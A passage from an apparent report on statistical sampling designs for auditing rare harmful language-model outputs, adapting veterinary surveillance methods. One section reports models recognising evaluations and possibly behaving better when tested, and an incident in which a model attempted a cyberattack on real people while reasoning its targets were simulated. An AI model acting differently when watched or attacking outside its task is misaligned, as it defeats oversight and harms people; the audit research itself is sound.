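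An AI judge could label that many, but the result would depend on knowing the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the true rate were 1.1%, a harmless model would fail about 95% of the time. Green's calculator can allow for uncertain error rates, which generally increases the sample further. If experts review every flag, the auditor doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate.

### Correcting an estimated rate

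Platforms that estimate harm rates from millions of AI labels may not review every flag. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of outputs that the judge flags is

measured rate = Se × true rate + f × (1 - true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate - f) / (Se - f).

Suppose the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1% and the judge catches every harmful output. In 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 100 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 0.2%, twice the true rate, and half the flags are false. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.999 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

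Dobi and colleagues use this example to show that false alarms matter far more than misses when violations are rare. If the judge also missed 10% of violations, the measured rate would still be 90% too high. Misses lower the measured rate only by the share of violations missed, while the relative error from false alarms grows as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore designs its labelling prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but corrects it when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. When the measured rate jumps, experts check the flagged posts that affect it most before anyone treats the change as real.

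A judge's mistakes can also understate the rate of more common harms. Under the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a judge with 80% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% overstates harm rates below about 0.5% and understates higher ones.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-alarm rate. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed a California survey in which 50 of 3,330 people, or 1.5%, tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The original investigators had estimated the true figure at between 2.5% and 4.2% after adjusting for the make-up of the sample. But the evidence on false alarms came from 401 samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter allowed for that uncertainty, left out the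 adjustment for the sample's make-up, and got an interval from 0% to 1.8%, which means nearly all the positives could have been false.

An auditor in the 0.1% example would face the same difficulty. Experts would have to label about 96,000 harmless outputs to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to estimate the harm rate to within a fifth. They could estimate the harm rate without a judge by reading the same number of random outputs. Reviewing only the flagged outputs takes far less work, because the judge flags about 200 of every 100,000. The auditor then corrects only for misses by dividing the rate of confirmed harmful outputs by the judge's sensitivity.

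Measuring that sensitivity requires checking many unflagged outputs, because missed harms are rare among them. If the judge catches 80% of harm, only about 1 in 5,000 unflagged outputs is harmful. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*. Their automated check of an AI agent that takes food orders passed all 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

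In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of these bugs, and the pass-or-fail check did not use the scores anyway. An auditor should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the form and the rule for raising a flag.

### Measuring the judge's error rates

Under WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, the international standard for animal-health surveillance, countries should specify a test's sensitivity and specificity for the species they are testing. An auditor likewise needs the judge's error rates for the outputs being audited. Recent measurements of these rates on harmful outputs vary widely.

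*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a DeepSeek-based judge with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, so its figures show disagreement between two models rather than confirmed errors.

| Source | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
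| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 13 of 112 (12%) | 1 of 88 (1%) |
| *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* | 26 of 62 (42%) | 13 of 338 (4%) |

The two judges in the last row agreed on 90% of responses, but mostly because they agreed about the safe ones.

The GPT-4o-mini figures also show that the estimate of a judge's sensitivity depends on how the validation sample was drawn. The researchers checked 100 responses that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and found that 13 of the passed responses were unsafe. If the judge had flagged only 10% of all responses, weighting the two groups accordingly would put its sensitivity at 46%, not the 88% that the table implies.

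Pinterest avoids this error by drawing its validation posts from the same weighted sample it uses to estimate prevalence. Dobi and colleagues explain that the correction needs error rates averaged over what users saw, and examples chosen for convenience can give different averages. Suppose a judge's false-alarm rate is 1% in high-risk clusters and 0.05% elsewhere. If 5% of outputs come from high-risk clusters, the rate across all traffic is about 0.1%. In a validation sample drawn equally from both groups, it would be 0.53%. An auditor who subtracted 0.53% from a measured rate of 0.2% would get a negative harm rate. Weighting each validation output by the inverse of its chance of selection recovers the 0.1% rate.

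### Blind spots shared with the risk score

Judges also miss some kinds of harm more often than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on Chinese responses. All seven missed more unsafe responses when the prompts used acrostics, which hide a message in positions such as the first character of each line.

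In a targeted audit, the risk score may rank low the same harms that the judge misses, especially if one model produces both the scores and the labels, or if the score was trained on the judge's past labels. Those harms then rarely enter the sample, and the judge tends to pass the ones that do.

Weighting can't correct for a judge that passes harmful outputs. In the earlier example with four outputs, the estimate was right on average even when the only harmful output, D, had the lowest risk score, but if the judge passes D, the estimate is always zero.

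Shared blind spots also weaken the random part of the audit, which is supposed to protect against bad scores. At the design prevalence, a random sample of 693 outputs has a 50% chance of finding harm with a perfect judge and a 43% chance with a judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs. If a new failure appears only in low-ranked clusters, and the judge catches just 20% of the harmful outputs there, the chance falls to 13%.

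Validation can overstate the judge's sensitivity, because most known harmful outputs come from high-risk clusters. Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful outputs in high-risk clusters and 50% in low-risk clusters. In a sample split equally between high-risk and low-risk clusters, its sensitivity appears to be 91%. Across all traffic it is only 66%, because about two-thirds of harmful outputs are in low-risk clusters.

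Using a judge from a different company may not help much. On a general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's models. The correlation was much lower between leading models and small open ones (0.07 compared with about 0.4), but the small models made far more errors.

The most direct check is for experts to read a random sample of unflagged outputs without seeing the scores. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of missed harm at about 1 in 1,000. That bound is too loose to rule out a shared blind spot when the design prevalence is 1 in 10,000, so the auditor has to assume a sensitivity for harms the score ranks low.

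## Where do prompts and outputs differ from herds and animals?

Auditors create prompt clusters by deciding which requests to group together, whereas herds exist before an inspector arrives. Herds aren't perfectly separate, since about 40% of Swiss cattle farms share summer pastures with others, but two inspectors in the same region will still count the same farms. Two auditors grouping the same log could produce a hundred clusters or a million.

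### Drawing the boundaries

In a hypothetical log, users rely on a million equally popular prompt templates. Ten templates make up a topic, and ten topics make up a subject area. A thousand of the templates, each in a different subject area, always produce harmful outputs, and the rest never do. The overall harm rate is 0.1% however the auditor groups the templates, but the figures for clusters vary widely with the grouping. The last column assumes that the auditor reads ten outputs per cluster and wants 95% audit sensitivity.

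| What counts as a cluster | Number of clusters | Share affected | Harm rate in affected clusters | rho | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1 | 29,950 |
| Topic | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.099 | 4,590 |
| Subject area | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.009 | 3,120 |

Merging templates into subject areas reduces the required sample because outputs from one template all get the same label, and ten outputs from a subject area come mostly from different templates. The intra-cluster correlation therefore depends partly on how the auditor draws cluster boundaries, and a value measured with one set of boundaries may not apply to another.

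Merging clusters also makes targeting less effective. If the auditor knew which clusters were affected, reading only those would cut the sample by a factor of up to 1,000 with templates, 100 with topics and 10 with subject areas. An auditor can keep the benefit of small clusters and avoid the correlation within them by scoring each template's risk and reading one output from each template selected. However, few logs contain enough confirmed harms to score that many clusters.

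Cluster boundaries can also make a claim about the share of affected clusters almost meaningless. If the auditor splits every harmless topic into its ten templates but leaves the affected topics whole, that share falls from 1% to about 0.1%, although no output has changed. The auditor should therefore fix the boundaries before anyone labels outputs, and state the design prevalence as a share of outputs.

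Prompts grouped by meaning can carry very different risks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, as different users might phrase them. They estimated each version's probability of getting a harmful answer and found that rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 alternatives.

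One of the 26 wordings produces harm more than a quarter of the time. If the other 25 produced almost none, and users typed all 26 equally often, the cluster's harm rate would be about 1%, and an auditor would see it as only mildly risky.

Because auditors can choose where to draw cluster boundaries, animal-surveillance methods transfer less well whenever an audit makes a claim about clusters or relies on a borrowed correlation. A simple random sample of outputs is unaffected because it doesn't use clusters.

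### Input risk and output risk

On the day of a test, an animal is either infected or not, so testing it again can only correct an error in the first test. A prompt has no such fixed status. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer now and a harmful one a minute later. The overall harm rate is therefore an average over prompts:

harm rate = sum over all prompts of (share of traffic × probability of a harmful output).

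Input risk comes from which prompts the model receives, and output risk comes from chance variation in its output for a given prompt.

Two models can have the same harm rate of 1 in 10,000 but fail in different ways. Model A fails every time on 1 in 10,000 prompts and never on the others, while model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any prompt. For either model, a random sample of 3,000 logged outputs has a 26% chance of including a harmful one. If the auditor runs each of those 3,000 prompts a hundred times, the chance of finding harm rises to nearly 100% for model B but stays at 26% for model A, because the sample probably contains none of the prompts that make model A fail.

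Angell and colleagues show that output risk can be substantial. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. They took one answer to each request with randomness off, then sampled 10,000 answers with it on.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | Requests with at least one: 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
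| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B (Ai2) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column probably includes some false alarms. An AI judge labelled the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. Even so, a single harmless answer is weak evidence of what a model will do when thousands of people ask the same thing.

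### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Ten thousand reruns per prompt would be expensive, and importance sampling can reduce the number. The auditor draws answers from a proposal model, which resembles the target model but produces the harm more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

probability of that answer under the target model / probability under the proposal model.

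The sum of these weights, divided by the number of answers drawn, estimates the target model's harm rate on that prompt. This is the same correction as dividing by the chance of selection, applied to answers instead of logged outputs.

For example, if the target model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal model 1 time in 5, harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0005. Five hundred answers from the proposal model contain about 100 harmful ones, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need a million answers to produce 100 harmful ones.

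That is the ideal case, where the proposal model produces every kind of harm more often than the target does. If half of the target's harmful answers are instead of a kind that the proposal model produces only 1 time in 100,000, about 99.5% of runs with 500 answers will contain none of that kind and give an estimate of half the true rate. The rest will usually contain one, with a weight of 5, and give an estimate about a hundred times the true rate. The estimate is right only on average, as with badly wrong risk scores.

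Angell and colleagues built their proposal models by altering the target model internally to weaken its safeguards, then chose the alteration that should give the least variable estimates. On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 answers from the altered models mostly gave the same estimates as 10,000 from the original models. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 are enough to estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions. The gain was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

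The evidence is strongest for the more common harms. If a prompt's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and Angell and colleagues excluded such prompts from their comparison. The comparison therefore can't confirm an estimate as low as 1 in 8 million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors of commercial models can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

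Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the highest harm probability among the prompts a model will receive. If a share s of prompts have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 - (1 - s)^n, the same formula as for finding an infected animal. The forecasts from 30% of the reworded requests fitted the other 70% well. But they split a single collection at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both parts. Forecasts will probably be worse when an auditor's test prompts differ from real traffic.

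### Continuing the promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal model. The method starts many answers at once with the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then continues about the same number from each group, copying some answers and dropping others, and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate.

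If two of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous, the method might continue 50 copies of those two and 50 copies of the other 98. Each copy in the dangerous-looking group then has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each copy in the other group has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is right on average even if the method sorts the answers badly.

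Bad sorting still makes the estimate noisier. In one test, a small model continued the opening of a children's story, and about 1 in 80,000 continuations were toxic. The best sorting methods, which used the model's internal activity in the early stages, were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by a toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random sorting was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best sorting, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

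Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. The spread of its results implies that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling, far from a gain of 10 to 20 times. A rival's implementation on one prompt isn't a fair overall test, but it suggests that the gain depends heavily on the task.

On three categories of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Each figure comes from only five runs. Two categories had harm rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, which are hardly rare, and there the new method's results varied about as much as plain samples of the same size would. For the third, with a harm rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much as plain samples would.

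The method from Liu and colleagues has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold in a story task so that more than six times as many outputs counted as toxic, then reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. Their method's estimates were within about 14% of that rate, while those from two proposal-based methods were off by about 60%. A proposal model tuned to one kind of harm may rarely produce another. If a developer keeps revising its safety policy, being able to reuse old samples could matter more to an auditor than a twofold saving.

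### Searching for rare inputs

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study input risk by estimating how often a random input leads to one particular token (a word or part of one). Their models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. The tokens they study have probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

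Their method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 internal states typical of the input, keeps the 40% or so that come closest to producing the token, and makes varied copies of those. Repeating this about 23 times reaches an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, since 0.4^23 is roughly 1 in a billion. Searching internal states avoids a problem with searching texts, where small changes can have large and unpredictable effects.

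Parulekar and Liu compare their method with other estimators rather than with plain sampling, which would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a 1 in a billion event at least once. Two methods that search among texts often found no cases and estimated the probability as zero. A third, which recombines parts of observed internal states, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased but took about seven minutes per estimate on a two-layer model, compared with about a second for the third method. They suggest that an auditor who fears catastrophe may still prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate.

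The new method's individual estimates could be badly wrong. The typical spread of errors across tokens ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the type of input. Repeated runs for the same token agreed closely, so an auditor could not detect the error by rerunning the method. The models had one to four layers, the inputs were strings of independent random tokens, and some of the internal states may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu call the estimates diagnostic evidence and not a guarantee of safety.

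Auditors can rerun prompts, which gives them a measurement that no vet can make. This helps in applying animal-disease surveillance methods to prompts, mainly for output risk. However, the best current methods save a modest and variable amount of effort, and they work best with access to the model's internals. None of them replaces a random sample of real prompts, because the auditor still has to know what users ask.

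### Rerun prompts and logged outputs

A rerun also differs from real use because a language model processes everything in the prompt and may treat the conversation as a test. A cow's infection doesn't depend on whether the vet is conducting a survey. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

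A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures for the model. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

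If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, reruns will understate its harm rate. For example, if a model suspects a test in 96% of reruns and is then a tenth as likely to produce harm, the reruns would show only 14% of its real harm rate. The auditor would need about seven times as many outputs to reach the planned sensitivity. The effect may be smaller for replayed user conversations, which probably look less like tests than scenarios that researchers invented.

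Awareness can also accompany worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people unrelated to the test it was taking. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought the situation was simulated. An auditor could apply the same rule to reruns, and treat a clean rerun as weaker evidence than a clean logged output.

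Logged outputs avoid the problem because they are what users actually received, however the model interpreted the conversation. Automated filters also let an auditor search far more logs than any rerun could cover. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from internal tests and training for signs that its models had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. If each incident had filled one transcript, a random sample would have had to include more than half of the 481 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

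The size of Anthropic's earlier scan did not make up for a gap in its coverage. The scan included about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set. A filter can also recognize web addresses far more easily than bad medical advice.

Those logs came from Anthropic's own tests and training. Logs of user traffic contain people's health problems, legal troubles and private messages, which limits who may read them and how much they may read. Users can also opt out of some measurements, such as OpenAI's of ChatGPT, and those who want harmful outputs have a reason to do so. If the auditor can't see 20% of traffic and harmful outputs are five times as common there, a measured rate of 0.1% means an overall rate of 0.18%.

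An AI judge could label private conversations and report only totals, but then no expert could check its flags, and false alarms would again dominate the results for rare harms. Rerunning real prompts has the same problem, since the prompts are private too. Auditors could avoid it by inventing prompts, but the results would no longer be tied to real traffic. Logs make a model easier to audit than livestock are to survey if the auditor has full access, but the audit is harder if privacy keeps the auditor from seeing the traffic most likely to contain harm.

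### Users who change their requests

Users who want harmful outputs can choose their prompts, and once they learn which clusters an auditor watches, they can try others. Publishing a sampling plan doesn't cause a virus to move to another herd. Farmers can respond to the plan, for example by selling suspect animals before an inspection or by not reporting signs of disease, but they can't choose which of their animals become infected.

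The table shows what happens to the running example's plan to read 433 high-risk outputs if some harm moves from high-risk to low-risk clusters while the overall harm rate stays at 0.1%.

| Share of high-risk harm that moves | New relative risk | Audit sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 95% |
| Half | 4.0 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 26% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

A random sample of the same size keeps its 35% sensitivity throughout, because users can't move to traffic that is less likely to be selected. This is another reason to keep part of the budget random. The auditor can also publish the overall sample size and results but show the risk scores only to a regulator, so that users can't tell which clusters are unwatched.

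How easily users can move between clusters depends partly on the boundaries. If the auditor groups prompts by meaning, a reworded request should stay in the same cluster. Boundaries based on keywords or exact templates would be much easier to cross. Users can also disguise a request's purpose, for example by presenting it as fiction, and a disguise that works on the model may well work on the clustering too.

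Users have little reason to move to less-watched clusters if the auditor only counts harmful outputs, but they have more if detection leads to banned accounts or repaired weaknesses. Repairs can shift the harm even if no user knows about the audit, because a developer that fixes what the auditor finds will mostly fix failures in the watched clusters. A growing share of the remaining harm then lies in other clusters, and the old risk scores become less accurate with each successful audit. Culling an infected herd also removes known cases, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to carry the infection to a farm that inspectors rarely visit.

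## What sample sizes does this predict for a realistic audit?

Suppose an auditor wants a 95% chance of detecting harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs. That rate lies between those OpenAI measured in ChatGPT for extremism and for help with violent wrongdoing. The model's traffic falls into 10,000 prompt clusters of equal size, and a risk score classifies 500 as high-risk. At the design prevalence, 1% of clusters are affected and 1% of the outputs in an affected cluster are harmful. High-risk clusters are ten times as likely to be affected as the rest. An AI judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, and experts check every flag, so no false alarms remain.

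Under these assumptions, about 34 of the 500 high-risk clusters are affected, and about 66 of the other 9,500. An output from a high-risk cluster is 6.9 times as likely to be harmful as a random output. Reading 50 outputs from an affected cluster gives a 36% chance of catching at least one harmful output.

### Five designs compared

The table applies the earlier formulas to five ways of drawing the sample. All its figures are calculations, and nobody has run these audits. Across the last three columns, the sample and the overall harm rate stay fixed, but the location of the harm changes. In the final column, all the harm comes from one of the 10,000 clusters, which produces harm every time.

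| Design | Outputs read | Audit sensitivity as planned | If the relative risk is 2 | If the relative risk is 1 | If one cluster produces all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | 33,285 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 823 random clusters, 50 outputs each | 41,150 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| High-risk outputs only | 4,825 | 95% | 56% | 35% | 34% |
| 118 high-risk clusters, 50 outputs each | 5,900 | 95% | 56% | 35% | 8% |
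| Mixed: 17,882 random and 2,233 high-risk outputs | 20,115 | 95% | 86% | 84% | 87% |

A worked example in the epiR guide provides a check on the first row. To show that no more than 10 people per 100,000 in a province have COVID-19, using a test that catches 85% of cases, health officials would need 31,586 negative results. That is slightly fewer than the first row's 33,285, despite the weaker test, because the province has only 193,000 people.

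Reading only high-risk outputs cuts the sample to about a seventh of its size. The mixed design, which has a random floor of 80%, cuts it by only 40%, but it is the only one of the three targeted designs whose sensitivity stays above 80% in every column.

Reading 50 outputs per cluster increases the total by less than a quarter, and the auditor has far fewer clusters to prepare for. The second design uses 823 clusters, while a random sample of 33,285 outputs would draw from about 9,600. But both cluster designs rely on harm being spread over many clusters. If one cluster produces all the harm, 823 random clusters have only an 8% chance of including it. The chance is also 8% when the auditor samples only high-risk clusters, because the harmful cluster has a 34% chance of being high-risk and the auditor reads from about a quarter of the high-risk clusters.

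An auditor who can read only 3,000 outputs cannot reach the target sensitivity with any design. Drawing all 3,000 from high-risk clusters would give 84% sensitivity if the relative risk really is 10, and drawing them at random would give 24%.

Targeting reduces the number of outputs the judge must check, but it may not reduce the number experts must review. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 14% of harmless outputs in high-risk clusters, the rate *SARSteer* reports from a human check of its AI judge, and 1% elsewhere. Experts would have to review about 680 flags from the 4,825 high-risk outputs, but only about 550 from the 33,285 random ones. If the judge is cheap to run and expert time is scarce, the random sample would be the better choice.

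### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the sample size needed for 95% audit sensitivity when one input changes at a time, rounded to the nearest hundred. These sizes assume the auditor knows about the change when planning.

| Change | Random outputs | High-risk outputs | High-risk clusters, 50 outputs each | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,300 | 4,800 | 5,900 | 20,100 |
| Half as many affected clusters | 66,600 | 9,700 | 11,900 | 40,200 |
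| Judge sensitivity of 45% instead of 90% | 66,600 | 9,700 | 10,700 | 40,200 |
| Relative risk of 5 instead of 10 | 33,300 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 21,600 |
| High-risk clusters make up 10% of traffic instead of 5% | 33,300 | 6,300 | 7,800 | 20,800 |

The design prevalence has the largest effect on sample size because reasonable values for it differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The auditor chooses this value, while the other inputs are estimates.

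In every design, halving the judge's sensitivity roughly doubles the required sample. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives similar results for estimating how often transcripts of AI agents contain violations. The estimate requires 147 transcripts if the grader catches 95% of violations and 292 if it catches half.

The relative risk affects only the targeted designs, but it is the hardest input to estimate. If it is really 1, the high-risk sample has to be 6.9 times as large as planned. A judge that catches 50% of harmful outputs instead of 90% would make the sample only 1.8 times as large.

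The concentration of harm affects the required sample size more than the first row of the table suggests. Suppose the overall rate stays at 1 in 10,000, but only 0.1% of clusters are affected, each with a harm rate of 10%. Random sampling still requires 33,300 outputs. Reading 50 outputs from each high-risk cluster requires 437 clusters, or 21,850 outputs, nearly four times as many as before. Even drawing high-risk outputs independently requires about 11,200, because the high-risk group contains only three or four affected clusters on average and has a 3% chance of containing none.

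### A harm rate of 1 in a million

If the threshold is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the three designs that draw outputs independently need 100 times as many outputs.

| Design | Outputs for 95% audit sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Random outputs | 3.3 million |
| Mixed, with an 80% random floor | 2.0 million |
| High-risk outputs only | 483,000 |

For a model that produces ten million outputs a day, 483,000 high-risk outputs are nearly a full day's supply. An AI judge could read that many, or 3.3 million random outputs, since Anthropic has scanned 481 million transcripts with automated filters. Expert review would limit the audit, because at the false-alarm rates above, experts would have to review about 68,000 flags from the high-risk sample or 55,000 from the random one.

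The 483,000 figure also assumes the harm is spread over many clusters. If 1% of clusters are affected, as before, and 1 in 10,000 of their outputs is harmful, the auditor could reach 95% sensitivity by reading about 1,000 outputs from every high-risk cluster. But an overall rate of 1 in a million could also mean that only one of the 10,000 clusters is affected, with a harm rate of 1%. That cluster has a 34% chance of being high-risk, so an auditor who reads only high-risk outputs can't get above 34% sensitivity, however many they read. The mixed design would still reach about 87%.

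Rerunning prompts may take less work than reading logs at such low rates, but plain reruns are not enough. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that sampling, for example, ten answers per prompt will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in a million answers. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on LessWrong, proposes blending the model in different proportions with a version that has had less safety training, measuring the harm rate for blends in which harm is common, and extrapolating to the original model. The post reports that this needs a thirtieth as many answers as plain sampling.

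However, an auditor shouldn't divide the 3.3 million by 30. Like the earlier methods for rerunning prompts, this one needs access that outside auditors rarely have, and it can't replace a random sample of real prompts. The extrapolated trend also might not hold all the way to the original model.

### What to publish with a clean result

If the mixed design finds nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, provided the relative risk is at least 10. Readers need several other figures to judge that claim.

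| What to publish | In the worked audit |
|---|---|
| Design prevalence, fixed before sampling | 1 in 10,000 outputs |
| Unit of analysis | One output, drawn independently |
| Outputs read | 17,882 random and 2,233 high-risk |
| Clusters covered, and how the auditor drew their boundaries | About 8,400 of 10,000 |
| Assumed relative risk and its source | 10, with the number of confirmed harms behind the estimate |
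| Audit sensitivity if the relative risk is 2 or 1 | 86% or 84% |
| Random floor | 80% |
| Upper bound from the random outputs alone | 1 in 5,400 |
| Judge error | Sensitivity of 90% with its confidence interval, the number of flags, and how many the experts overturned |
| Traffic with no chance of selection | Its share of all traffic, and the reason |
| Model version and dates | Those of the log |

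Readers can use the bound from the random outputs alone to see how much of the claim depends on the risk scores. A veterinary calculator from Ausvet already makes a similar comparison for surveys with no positive results. It uses the number of animals tested in each herd to calculate the survey's sensitivity twice, once with the assumed relative risk and once as if the sampling had been representative.

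The dates matter because harm rates can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one ChatGPT deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

Auditors of large online platforms have a further reason to document their sampling, because under EU rules the purpose of sampling is to minimize "detection risk", the risk that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) argues that an audit's integrity depends on documenting its sampling choices clearly. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues store the sampled posts, their weights, the labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and judge model for each daily run, so that anyone with access can trace a published figure back to its data.

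A real audit of a mental-health chatbot shows why audits should state the unit and the denominator. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 random conversations with Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the research team works. An AI judge screened every conversation for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's safety classifier had missed, and found three in which a user disclosed self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources.

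Those three failures are 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, but 0.015% of all 20,000. Mistaking the first figure for the overall failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of 25. Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's labels and found no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the overall rate. That random review had only about a 9% chance of including any of the three known failures.

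In Stamatis and colleagues' random sample, the judge caught all six conversations that involved suicide risk or self-harm. With so few cases, they report a wide 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, from 54% to 100%. If the judge in the worked audit had the same interval, the mixed design's sensitivity could range from 83% to 96%.

### Has anyone tested this on model outputs?

No published study seems to have used the veterinary formulas to plan an audit of model outputs and then checked whether the audit found harm as often as the formulas predict. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from epidemic surveillance to analyse databases of reported incidents, not samples of outputs. Its statistical analysis of self-driving car incidents in one such database agreed with California's mandatory reports barely more often than expected by chance.

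Software engineers have tested a similar idea on other kinds of model. *DeepSample* (2024) describes methods that pick test inputs in proportion to their predicted chance of failure, then correct the estimate for the unequal selection. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella compared 12 such strategies with random sampling on 17 models that classify computer code. Selecting inputs the model was uncertain about helped find failures early, but the benefit varied substantially between tasks and models. They left out generated text because most of the risk measures don't apply to it directly.

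*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) covers generated text. Its method uses an AI judge's confidence to choose which responses a human reviews, and it limits the share of unsafe responses that go unreviewed. The method reduced reviewing effort, but 30% of the responses in its main safety test were unsafe, so the result provides little evidence about how it would perform when unsafe responses are rare.

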